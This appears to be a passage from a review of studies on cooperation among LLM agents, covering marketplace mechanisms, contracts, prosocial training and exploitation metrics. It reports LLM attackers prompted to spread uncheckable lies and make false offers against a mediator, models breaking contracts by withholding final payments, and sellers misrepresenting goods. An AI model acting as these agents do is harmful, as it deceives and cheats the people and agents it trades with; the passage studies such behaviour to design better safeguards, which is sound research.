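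Each agent can trade only with seven to nine neighbours. It sees how often each past partner defected, along with details of their trades in the last five rounds, and it can send private messages or public warnings. These features are present in all eight conditions. The baseline adds nothing to them, and each of the other conditions adds one mechanism:

- Under mediation, both sides of a trade can hand it to a neutral program, which then makes the exchange.
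- Under network rewiring, agents can cut links to defectors and request new neighbours, guided by public reputation scores.
- Under governance, an outside regulator warns, fines and suspends agents with suspicious records.
- Under contracting, two agents can sign a contract for a trade, and an agent that breaks it pays the other 6.
- Global reputation publishes a score for every agent.
- In the judicial condition, a victim can pay 1 to file a complaint. A guilty defendant loses 5, of which the victim receives 3.
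- Under costly sanctions, an agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another.

After round 50, Ng and Shen added four programs that always defect. They added four more after round 100 and eight after round 150, so these programs made up 16 of the 34 participants by the end. The table gives the honest agents' average cumulative payoff.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50 (no planted defectors) | Rounds 151–200 (16 planted defectors) | All 200 rounds |
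|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Governance | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Baseline | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracting | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Global reputation | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Judicial | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation performed best, at 29% above the baseline, while four of the seven mechanisms did worse than having no mechanism. Reputation alone was weak, as in *CoopEval*. The published score changes slowly because each trade counts for only a tenth of it. An agent that starts with a perfect score of 1 must defect seven times in a row before its score falls below one half. Agents did better when they could also drop bad partners, which agrees with the earlier results on partner choice.

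Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for sanctions to second-order free-riding, but this cannot be the whole explanation. If agents had only declined to punish, they should have earned about as much as in the baseline, but they earned 189 in the first 50 rounds, compared with 318 in the baseline. They probably punished each other, which reduces the group's total earnings by 4 for every unit an agent spends on a sanction. The same objection applies to Ng and Shen's explanation of the judicial condition, that the filing fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints.

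### Why the studies disagree about contracts

Contracting ranked first in *CoopEval* but fell below the baseline in the marketplace. Much of this difference comes from the baselines the two studies used. *CoopEval* compared contracts with a one-shot game in which agents had almost no other way to sustain cooperation, so it attributed nearly all of the gain to contracts. The marketplace agents met the same neighbours repeatedly and remembered who had cheated them. They already averaged more than 6 per round in the first 50 rounds of the baseline, so contracts could add little.

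Contracts also took more work in the marketplace, where the agents had to propose, review and sign a separate one for each trade. In *CoopEval*, they voted on one contract and signed it once. Of 4,817 marketplace contracts, agents rejected 723, and another 725 expired unanswered. 3,330 reached the delivery stage, and one side broke 708 of those.

The penalty may have been too small. It was fixed at 6, the value of two consumed units, however large the trade was. An agent that withheld three units and swapped them elsewhere could gain up to 9. In *CoopEval*, the agents could set the payment as high as they liked.

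Ng and Shen place more weight on the drop in trading, from 12,563 trades in the baseline to 2,717 under contracting. But the number of trades is a poor measure of welfare here, perhaps because agents put larger quantities into each contract. Honest agents earned only 7% less under contracting than in the baseline, and under mediation they earned more than in the baseline, with 8,330 trades.

Contracting trailed the baseline by 47 in the first 50 rounds, 23 in the next 50 and 13 in the 50 after that, then led by 4 at the end. This pattern fits the idea that contracts have a constant drawback and a benefit that grows with the number of defectors. A platform whose users rarely cheat might therefore lose by requiring contracts, while one with many unknown traders might gain.

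The two studies disagree less about how contracts compare with mediation. Contracting had a clear advantage in *CoopEval* only in the three-player game, and every trade in the marketplace involves two agents. Ng and Shen's prompt also helped mediation in the marketplace. Its example was a sound rule, in which the mediator completes the trade if both sides delegate and cancels it if only one does, and it described delegation as the agent's strongest tool against defection. The *CoopEval* prompt left the rule blank and contained no such advice.

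A third experiment shows how a contract can displace useful informal deals. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. On some boards, each agent needed exactly two chips from the other to reach the goal. Agents could promise to pay for each other's steps, but they could break these promises. In some conditions, they could first negotiate an enforced contract that named the squares each would pay for.

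Without a contract, both players reached the goal in 61% of games. The rate was 79% when a model turned the agreement into a structured list that software carried out, and 46% when the agreement stayed in ordinary language and a model judged at each step whether it applied.

Both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 of the two squares each player needed, so the players still had to make further deals. They proposed fewer than half as many under the ordinary-language contracts as under the structured ones. When they turned a deal down, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time under the ordinary-language contracts and 74% under the structured ones. They apparently treated an incomplete agreement as enough. Five of the six models played each board only once per condition, but the experiment covered 20 boards of this type.

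### How much depends on enforcement

*CoopEval* carried out every contract automatically, and the high score contracting achieved there depends on this. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed enforcement in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. In their simulation, a customer and a supplier carry out a catering contract over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries, and only the partner can punish a breach. They tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol against a program that honours the contract as long as its partner does.

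The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as customer, which typically withheld the last payment after all the goods had arrived. A supplier with nothing left to deliver cannot retaliate, which is the problem of a known end date. The models kept breaching contracts that were easy to fulfil, so difficulty was not the cause. Breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when Sajja and colleagues told the models either not to defect first or that the dealings would be repeated. The models also earned less with either prompt, so an owner seeking the highest profit would have a reason to leave it out.

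A deposit can enforce honesty without a central monitor. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop in which GPT-4o sellers know the quality of their goods and GPT-4o buyers learn it only after paying. When ratings were the only check on them, the sellers advertised poor goods as good ones. In the other version, a seller could back its claim with a deposit. A buyer could then pay a fixed fee to challenge the claim and collect the deposit if the claim was false.

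A seller that passes off a poor product as a good one saves the difference in production cost, but it loses its deposit if the buyer challenges. Cheating on a claim backed by a deposit is therefore unprofitable once the deposit times the chance of a challenge exceeds that saving. The buyer has a reason to challenge as long as the deposit is larger than the fee. Deposits reduced deception and improved welfare compared with ratings alone, although the experiment used only one model.

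### Whether mediation withstands attack

After mediation ranked first in the marketplace, Ng and Shen tried to make it fail. They replaced the simple defectors with attackers controlled by DeepSeek-V3 and wrote six versions of the attackers' prompt. The strongest version told attackers to turn honest traders against each other. An attacker would cite a real trade from the public record and add a claim that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. The attackers also made attractive offers and then defected on them.

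| Attackers | Honest agents' payoff | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple defectors | 1556 | |
| Version 1, basic instructions | 1773 | +14.0% |
| Version 2, general disinformation | 1489 | −4.3% |
| Version 3, lies based on real trades | 1452 | −6.7% |
| Version 4, aimed at well-connected agents | 1519 | −2.4% |
| Version 5, lies to both sides of a pair | 1519 | −2.4% |
| Version 6, uncheckable claims and false offers | 1350 | −13.3% |

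Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not defeat it. However, they ran each condition only once. The first attack raised the honest agents' payoff by 14.0%, while the sixth and strongest lowered it by 13.3%. They suggest that the first group of attackers accidentally gave the market more trading partners, but chance could equally explain both changes. If identical runs can differ by 14%, the experiment cannot show that the sixth attack did any harm, or that it did no more than 13.3%. The same doubt applies to the ranking of mechanisms, especially to the 7% gap between contracting and the baseline. Mediation's 29% lead is harder to attribute to chance, but it also rests on one run per condition.

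In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 with simple defectors to 1,367 under the sixth attack. This drop supports a real effect, since it is what one would expect if the messages had spread distrust. Repeated runs would show whether it is larger than the normal variation.

The test for robustness is also easy to pass. Ng and Shen call a mechanism robust if honest agents still earn a positive total under the strongest attack, compared with the baseline under the same attack. All eight conditions, including costly sanctions, kept payoffs positive against the simple defectors. The six prompted attacks targeted only mediation, so the required comparison with the baseline is missing. Without it, we can't tell how much of the resilience came from the mediator and how much from the agents' memory of who had cheated them.

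The sixth prompt also told attackers to vote for a mediator rule that would complete trades even if only one side had delegated, but they joined too late to vote. The agents voted on the rule once, at the start, and the first attackers joined after round 50. On an open platform, hostile agents could be present when the participants choose the rules.

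## What contracts leave out, and the case for prosocial agents

In *CoopEval*, a contract could attach a payment to every action an agent might take. Agreements about real work rarely cover every action, partly because effort is often hidden. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not distinguish all the situations or actions that matter for welfare.

### Gaps in a long-term contract

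In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), the economist Oliver Hart describes a power company that builds a plant next to a coal mine. The company and the mine's owner sign a long-term contract for the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs less to mine but more to burn, and nothing in the contract forbids it. The mine's owner can now charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because the power company would otherwise have to bring coal from far away. A power company that expects this may instead build its plant at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport.

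Hart and Sanford Grossman argued that the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. If the plant buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal. But the mine's manager then has less reason to look for better ways to run it, because the owner can veto any idea or claim part of the gain. The best owner is therefore the party whose effort matters more, counting only effort that a contract cannot secure.

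A company could likewise buy a supplier and have both firms' agents pursue one goal. On an open platform the owners stay separate, so something else has to cover the gaps in their contracts, and better drafting will not remove all of those gaps. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can specify the right reward for every output of a language model, because there are too many possible outputs.

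### A visible action with hidden effort

Suppose Bill and Rose can mend their caps before handing them over. Mending costs an agent 0.5 and makes the cap worth 1 more to the other agent. The platform can detect whether a cap changes hands, but not whether anyone mended it. An agent that keeps its cap must pay its partner 1.5, so both hand their caps over, but each still has to decide whether to mend its cap first.

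| | Partner mends | Partner does not mend |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent mends** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 3 |
| **Agent does not mend** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

This is a second prisoner's dilemma inside the first. An agent gains 0.5 by not mending its cap, whatever its partner does. The contract raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 2, but self-interested agents will not reach 2.5. A larger payment would not change this, because an agent owes the same amount whether or not it mended its cap.

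A prosocial agent mends if it gives its partner's payoff more than half the weight it gives its own, because mending lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1.

### The multitask problem

A contract can also do harm by rewarding only the measurable part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss the dispute over paying teachers for their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

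Holmstrom and Milgrom use a model of home renovation to analyse the problem. A contractor divides its time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and care over details, which the homeowner cannot. Without any care, the job is worthless. The contractor is content to work, say, ten hours and to split them as the homeowner asks. On a fixed wage, it might spend five hours on each task. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour of care and is no more tiring, so the contractor spends all its time on speed. The best contract in this model is therefore a fixed wage.

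The result depends on the contractor already being willing to work without a bonus. An agent that works only for a bonus would take the fixed wage and neglect both tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that another remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. Strong incentives for the first worker then draw no effort away from the second worker's tasks. For example, a software company could pay one agent by the number of tests its code passes and pay another a flat fee to review the code.

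### The cooperation gap

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) use the idea of incomplete contracts in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* to argue that rules alone cannot make AI agents cooperate fully. They describe the world as a set of possible states, each with a known probability. A contract groups these states into cells and applies one rule to each cell. A cell is *incontractible* if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states.

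In their fishing game, for example, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. In one version, the fish they leave behind multiply by either 1.5 or 2.5 before the next month. For a full lake to recover completely, each agent can take at most 6.7 tons if the growth rate is 1.5, and 12 tons if it is 2.5. A contract that cannot refer to the growth rate has to set a single limit, which will be wrong in at least one case.

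The *cooperation gap* of a mechanism *M* is the welfare that self-interested agents lose on average, even if they always reach the best available Nash equilibrium:

Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\*(*ω*) − *W*ₛᵢ(*M*, *ω*)].

Here *ω* is the state, *W*\* is the highest possible welfare in that state, and *W*ₛᵢ is the welfare in the best equilibrium among self-interested agents. E is the average over all states, weighted by their probabilities.

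Theorem 6 shows that the gap is positive for every mechanism the designer may use. It assumes that, whichever mechanism the designer chooses, there is some chance of a state in which no welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium (Property 5). Every equilibrium in such a state falls short of the highest welfare, and equilibria in other states can at best match it, so the average shortfall must be positive.

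### How much the theorem proves

The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from Property 5, the assumption that self-interested agents will sometimes miss the best outcome. The theorem adds only that this lowers average welfare. A designer needs to know how often Property 5 holds.

The cooperation gap can be zero even when there is an incontractible cell. Suppose the fishing contract heavily fines any agent whose catch differs from what most of the others took. Everyone taking 6.7 tons is then an equilibrium, and so is everyone taking 12. If the agents know the growth rate, they can choose the right catch even though the contract does not mention growth. They might settle on the wrong equilibrium, but the gap is still zero because it depends only on the best one.

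Huang and colleagues give two conditions that do guarantee Property 5 in a social dilemma. One is that some agent could depart from the best outcome without changing anything the designer can prove, as in the mending example. The other is that fines are capped below the gain from defecting.

Many incomplete contracts meet neither condition. For example, if buyers complain slightly more often about careless work than about careful work, a large enough fine for complaints makes care worthwhile. Huang and colleagues accept that their result does not apply when contracts cover everything, or when payments are unlimited and depend on the right outcome. They reasonably consider complete contracts unrealistic, but a contract can omit a great deal and still make the best outcome an equilibrium.

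A partner may also be able to act on evidence that would not convince a platform. Rose can see that Bill's cap is torn when it arrives, even if she cannot prove that he neglected it. If they trade repeatedly, she can respond by ceasing to mend hers. If the payment for keeping a cap also stays in place, this threat deters Bill once the continuation probability is at least one half. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* therefore overstates the theorem by summarising it as a proof that no mechanism can eliminate the gap under incomplete contracts. One version of Huang and colleagues' abstract refers to "no realistic mechanism", while the conference listing of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* has the more cautious "no common mechanism".

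Corollary 7 is stronger because it gives a single minimum gap for all mechanisms. This does not follow from Theorem 6 alone, since a series of ever better mechanisms could bring the gap arbitrarily close to zero. Huang and colleagues rule this out by assuming a finite number of states. The gap is then at least *p* × *γ*, where *p* is the probability of the rarest state and *γ* is the smallest welfare loss from any outcome that is not the best.

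The mending example has only one state, so *p* is 1. The smallest loss is 0.5, when just one agent fails to mend its cap, and the actual gap is 1. With a thousand equally likely states, the guaranteed loss would be only a thousandth of *γ*. The bound shows that the gap is not zero, but may be a poor estimate of its size.

The bound also applies only to equilibria in which agents do not randomise, and some games have none. If agents can randomise, an equilibrium might produce the best outcome almost every time, with an average loss far below *γ*. This cannot happen in the mending example, because the agent always does better by not mending.

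### Whether contracts have to be incomplete

Economists disagree about how much incompleteness limits contracts. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that parties who can forecast the probabilities of their own payoffs can write a contract in terms of those payoffs, even if they can't describe the physical events that might occur. The power plant, for example, can foresee that the mine may overcharge it without knowing that ash will be the reason. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, points to a tension between assuming that parties are rational and that they face costs in writing contracts.

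In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin accepts that an inability to describe events can matter when the argument's conditions fail. One condition is that the parties can commit never to renegotiate. Hart and John Moore responded with *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), which offers a rigorous model of why contracts are incomplete. Software agents might find it easier than firms to rule out renegotiation, because they can sign a contract as code that neither side can change.

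### Experiments with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested five models in prisoner's dilemmas and Stag Hunts, using AI-risk stories from Cobben and colleagues. In the main version, each agent chose whether to cooperate and whether to put in high or low effort. Some pairs had no contract, some negotiated an agreement that nobody enforced, and some negotiated one that a separate model turned into code. The code could fine an agent, transfer payoffs or override an action, but it had no access to the agents' effort.

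Both agents received prompts to maximise their own payoff, prompts to maximise the group's total, or prompts with neither goal. The table shows how often pairs in the prisoner's dilemma reached the best outcome, in which both cooperate and make a high effort.

| Contract | Selfish goal | No goal set | Prosocial goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Agreed but not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
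| Enforced by code | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated in 82% of cases but reached the best outcome in only about 40%, because many chose low effort. Prosocial agents did better by about 60 percentage points. Hidden effort accounts for most of this difference, which fell to 16 points when Huang and colleagues removed the choice of effort. The remaining difference could be due to chance.

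These percentages exaggerate the loss, however. Under Huang and colleagues' payoff formula, two agents that must cooperate might earn 10 each if both make a high effort and 6 each if both make a low effort. If only one makes a low effort, it earns 12 and its partner earns 7. An agent whose partner makes a low effort therefore does better with a high effort, earning 7 instead of 6. The outcome with one high effort and one low effort is an equilibrium with a total payoff of 19, compared with 20 for the best outcome. The table counts this equilibrium as a complete failure, even though the cooperation gap is only 1.

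Selfish agents did considerably worse than that equilibrium, earning 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract. Part of their loss came from failing to coordinate or to cooperate at all, in addition to the unavoidable loss in the theorem.

The prosocial agents' near-perfect scores mainly show that the models can find the largest sum, because the agents were told to maximise the total payoff and given a list of all the payoffs. Their partners had the same instruction, so no agent tried to exploit them.

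Agents with no set goal did about as well under unenforced agreements as under enforced ones. In Stag Hunt they did better, reaching the best outcome 94.4% of the time without enforcement and 82.4% with it. For these agents, a contract's value came from the agreement itself. Huang and colleagues' sample prompt tells agents to honour their commitment, which may partly explain why unenforced agreements worked. But when given a selfish goal, four of the five models never reached the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma under an unenforced agreement.

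A smaller test with Grok 4.1 Fast varied only whether the agents expected the contract to be enforced. In the one-shot games, they broke the contract 27.3% of the time when they expected no enforcement and 4.0% of the time when they expected it.

### Badly written contracts

The fishing game lasted up to 12 months. In the version with steady growth, the fish doubled each month, so each agent could take 10 tons a month and the group could catch 600 tons over the game. Across all versions, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the fish stock last about four months longer. Unenforced contracts added about 30 tons. Enforced contracts lowered the catch by 28 tons under steady growth and had no clear effect when growth varied.

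Under steady growth, the agents could have written the ideal rule, so incompleteness cannot explain their poor result. They often set limits far too low. One group of GPT-4o agents allowed each member only 1.5 tons a month until the lake recovered to 75 tons. Agents also rarely corrected such mistakes, renegotiating in only 12.2% of the rounds in which their contract was clearly inefficient.

Selfish agents still tried to exceed the cap in 28.2% of rounds when contracts were enforced, compared with 38.7% when they were not. Under enforced contracts, the software reduced their catch to the permitted amount.

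### How much weight models give to others

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gives to others' payoffs without being told to. In their formula, an agent maximises its own payoff plus *λ* times the total welfare. At a *λ* of 1, an agent gives its partner's payoff half the weight of its own, which is the threshold for cooperating in the cap game. They fitted *λ* to each model's choices in 30 games with no contract, no hidden effort and no set goal. To allow for mistakes, they assumed a model chooses better actions more often, but not always.

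| Model | Fitted *λ* | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.10 | 3.28 to 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0 to 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.00 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0 to 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.00 | 0 to 0 |

Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, gave others enough weight to cooperate in the cap game. Its estimated weight of 10 is uncertain because its choices were erratic and 10 was the highest value the search allowed. A negative weight would have fitted GPT-5.4 Mini's choices better, but the method excluded negative values.

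A high *λ* does not prove that a model cares about others, because a model that cooperates out of habit would also receive one. Huynh and colleagues found models that contributed to a shared pool even when this helped nobody.

### Changing the rules or changing the agents

Huang and colleagues conclude that developers must build agents to be intrinsically prosocial. They prove that in a social dilemma, the best outcome becomes an equilibrium if the agents care enough about total welfare and can tell which outcome is best. Prosocial fishers who do not know how fast the fish will grow, for example, may still take the wrong amount.

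The main objection to prosocial agents is that others can exploit them. In the mending example, a prosocial agent with a selfish partner ends with 1.5 and the partner with 3, whereas two selfish agents get 2 each. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can cause a shared resource to collapse, and can gain more than the others if it is the only one exploiting them. They suggest that agents could check each other's source code for prosociality before cooperating, but an owner could show one prompt and run the agent on another.

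If everyone else's agent is prosocial, an owner gets 3 by sending a selfish agent and 2.5 by sending a prosocial one, so owners have a reason to send selfish agents. A platform also cannot require every developer to train for prosociality. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, therefore tested whether one cooperative agent could get the others to cooperate.

In one experiment, two teams of five agents each discussed and voted on whether to cooperate with the other team. A single Qwen3-14B agent, trained on examples of cooperative reasoning and persuasion, raised its team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. The rate was only 38% when the trained agent could announce its vote but not argue for it. However, it was persuading teammates who shared its interests, which is easier than persuading a rival. The training data also excluded examples of retaliation, so a defector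 might easily exploit such an agent.

Hsing and colleagues then had populations of 100 agents trade for food and prompted every agent to exploit others. Agents running on the trained model completed trades in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for the untrained model. Training can therefore still affect how an agent behaves when its owner tells it to be selfish. But every agent in the successful population had been trained, and an owner who wants a ruthless agent can choose a different model.

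Concern for total welfare can also have bad results. It may lead agents to sacrifice one agent for the rest, a problem that Huang and colleagues excluded by design. They cite work by Caragiannis and colleagues proving that altruism can do harm in some congestion games, where agents compete for shared routes. Two pricing agents that care about each other's profits would form a cartel. Since agents that each behave well can still cause harm together, Trivedi and colleagues want designers to work on the institutions in which agents interact, as well as on the agents themselves.

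Training agents to be prosocial also runs into the problem of incompleteness. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract and argues that developers unavoidably misspecify it. An instruction to care about others is also incomplete, because it does not specify whose welfare counts or how to weigh it. The paper proposes building AI that fills such gaps as people do, by drawing on the social and legal structures that surround a contract.

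Contracts and prosocial agents can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The contract's payment for keeping a cap limits how much a prosocial agent's owner can lose to a selfish partner, because the agent gets 1.5 with the payment and −0.5 without it. Even weak prosociality can cover small gaps in the contract. An agent with a *λ* of 0.11, the value for GPT-5.4, gives its partner's payoff about a tenth as much weight as its own. It would mend the cap if doing so lowered its own payoff by 0.05, but not by 0.5.

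## How exploitation is measured

The owner of a prosocial agent needs to know how much a selfish partner can take from it and how often that happens. Most experiments report how often agents cooperate or how much they earn on average, and both figures can be high even when one agent loses heavily.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how strongly an outcome tempts agents to change their behaviour. For each agent, take the most it could gain by switching to another action while the others keep theirs, then add up these gains:

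Exploitability(*a*) = Σᵢ [max *uᵢ*(*aᵢ*′, *a*₋ᵢ) − *uᵢ*(*a*)].

Here *a* is the set of actions the agents chose, *uᵢ* is agent *i*'s payoff, *a*₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and the maximum runs over all of agent *i*'s possible actions *aᵢ*′. A score of 0 means the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sum to measure how far a population of strategies is from equilibrium.

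If Bill and Rose both hand over their caps, each could gain 1 by keeping theirs, so exploitability, the sum of these possible gains, is 2. If only Rose keeps hers, only Bill could gain 1 by switching, so exploitability is 1. If both keep their caps, neither could gain by switching, so exploitability is 0. A designer who minimised exploitability alone would therefore steer the agents to mutual defection, the worst outcome for the pair.

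A side payment of 1.5 from a lone defector to its victim reverses the order. Mutual cooperation now scores 0, because an agent that defected would drop from 2 to 1.5. Mutual defection scores 1, because each agent could gain 0.5 by cooperating alone. Exploitability is thus a good test of whether a mechanism makes cooperation stable, but the designer needs another measure to tell whether a stable outcome is good.

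### Cooperation rates and average payoffs

The table compares several measures on the three possible outcomes of the cap game. Nash social welfare, one of the measures Cobben and colleagues define, multiplies the two players' gains over their lowest possible payoffs. Equality is 1 when payoffs are equal and falls as they diverge.

| Measure | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
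| Exploitability | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploitability with the side payment | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cooperation rate | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Average payoff | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Nash social welfare | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each cap that changes hands adds 1 to the total payoff, so the average payoff here is always 1 plus the cooperation rate, and reporting both adds no information.

The cooperation rate and the average payoff don't show who loses from defection. Suppose Bill hands over his cap in all ten rounds and Rose never does. The cooperation rate is 50% and the average payoff is 1.5, but Bill gets nothing and Rose gets 3 per round. If both cooperate in five rounds and both defect in the other five, the rate and the average are the same, but each agent averages 1.5 per round and neither exploits the other.

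Published results can hide exploitation in the same way. In Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas between copies of the same model, both copies cooperated in 47% of games and both defected in 32%. In the remaining 21%, apart from a few games with unusable answers, one copy must have exploited the other. The remainder was 29% for GPT-5.1 and 7% for Grok 4.1 Fast, which defected so consistently that it rarely faced a cooperator it could exploit.

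A more direct measure is how much less a cooperator gets when its partner defects than when both cooperate. In the cap game this loss is 2. The side payment reduces it to 0.5, and for an agent that delegates to the mediator it is 1. The loss measures the harm from one defection but not how common defection is. If one partner in ten defects, a cooperator loses an average of 0.2 per round without the side payment and 0.05 with it. The loss also doesn't measure the temptation to defect, since a partner that refuses to delegate reduces the delegating agent's payoff by 1 but gains nothing by refusing.

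### Measures for longer games

In a gridworld, agents move around a grid over many steps, and no single action counts as defection. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduces four measures based on what happens to the group. Let *N* be the number of agents, *T* the number of steps in an episode and *Rᵢ* agent *i*'s total reward.

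- **Efficiency** is the group's reward per step, Σᵢ *Rᵢ* / *T*.
- **Equality** is 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| / (2*N* Σᵢ *Rᵢ*), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- **Sustainability** is Σᵢ *tᵢ* / *N*, where *tᵢ* is the average step at which agent *i* collects a reward. It is low if agents exhaust the resource early.
- **Peace** is (*NT* − *K*) / *T*, where *K* counts the steps that agents spend in time-out after another agent has hit them with a beam.

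The measures can move in opposite directions. In Perolat and colleagues' game, agents harvest apples that regrow faster when more apples are left nearby. As the agents became better at harvesting, they depleted the apples, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many as they had when moving at random. They then learned to knock each other out of the game for 25 steps at a time. This reduced peace, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at once.

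An orchard may be efficient and sustainable even when one agent controls it. On maps with walled regions that had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the rewards for a long time, and equality fell. But equality alone cannot identify exploitation, because agents may earn different amounts through skill or luck, and because mutual defection in the cap game gets a perfect equality score.

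The equality formula can also give meaningless values when rewards are negative. One of the contract experiments used the cap game with every payoff lowered by 3, so that a lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3. The formula then gives 1.5, although perfect equality is 1. The result can also be negative. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) reports an average equality of −1.75 for one method in a river-cleaning game, where agents lose reward by cleaning.

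Sustainability scores need similar care, because agents can score well while collecting few rewards. Steady harvesting over 1,000 steps scores about 500, the middle of the episode, so 500 is a good result. In Gallego's apple-gathering game, a simple learning algorithm had the highest sustainability of any method, at 508, because its rewards were spread over the whole episode. But it collected few of them, and its efficiency was the lowest, at 0.77, compared with 4.59 for the best programs written by a language model.

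Despite these flaws, using several measures together can reveal problems that a single measure misses. In the river-cleaning game, a group can earn the same low reward because too few agents clean or because too many do. Gallego expects too little cleaning to show up as low sustainability, and too much as low equality, because the cleaners give up reward while others pick the apples. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program for the agents and revised it three times, it reached an efficiency of 2.75 if it was given all four measures after each attempt and 1.79 if it was given only the average reward. Each figure comes from three independent runs, and the results for the two conditions overlapped.

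### What an average hides

In the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*, the six models averaged a payoff of 1.097 without a mechanism, close to the 1 they would get if all defected. But GPT-4o, which the others exploited, averaged 0.722, while the other five each averaged more than 1.

Contracts make such figures harder to interpret. On *CoopEval*'s scale, where full cooperation scores 1, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracting and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557. Claude scored between 0.81 and 0.89 in three of the four games, so its low average comes from the public goods game. The table shows each model's payoff in that game before scaling. Each player receives 1.5 if everyone contributes fully and 1 if everyone free-rides.

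| Model | Average payoff with contracts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.776 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.642 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.605 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.497 |
| GPT-4o | 1.261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.846 |
| All models | 1.438 |

Claude ended with less than if nobody had contributed, even though the overall average suggests success. Three models earned more than they would have under full cooperation. The highest average a group can reach is 1.5, so their extra payoff came at other players' expense.

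This could have happened because a player free-rode while others contributed, or because a contract transferred payoff from one player to another. Transfers are the more likely explanation. Payments cancel out across the group, so an average of 1.438 means that players contributed about 88% of the time. Without transfers, a player that always contributed would average 0.846 only if its partners contributed about 35% of the time.

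Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. They report that this problem usually faded once GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which occasionally defected, became rarer. Qwen's high payoff fits this account, but GPT-4o earned less than it would have under full cooperation. Claude's figure is also very uncertain (±0.624), so a few extreme contracts may have caused most of the loss.

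Researchers would need each signed contract, the actions that followed, and each player's payoff before and after transfers to settle the question. If Claude earned close to 1.5 before transfers, its shortfall came from payments under the contracts. If it earned much less, its partners were free-riding. The contracts would also show whether Claude had agreed to an unequal division or had owed a penalty it failed to foresee. Only some of these cases count as exploitation. When Bill paid Rose 0.9 under a contract in the earlier example, she took nearly all the gain, but neither defected and both preferred the contract to having none.

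A score above 1 does not prove bad intent, even when no payments are possible. Under mediation, Claude averaged 2.083 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it must sometimes have received 3 from a partner that cooperated alone. It could have received this by delegating, because the usual mediator keeps a delegating agent's cap when the partner hands over its own without delegating.

### How the choice of partners changes the score

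An agent's payoff depends on whom it meets. If a share *c* of partners always cooperate and the rest always defect, a cooperator in the cap game averages 2*c* and a defector 1 + 2*c*. The same defector averages 2.6 when 80% of its partners cooperate and 1 when none do. Tewolde and colleagues therefore hold that, in games like these, researchers can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population.

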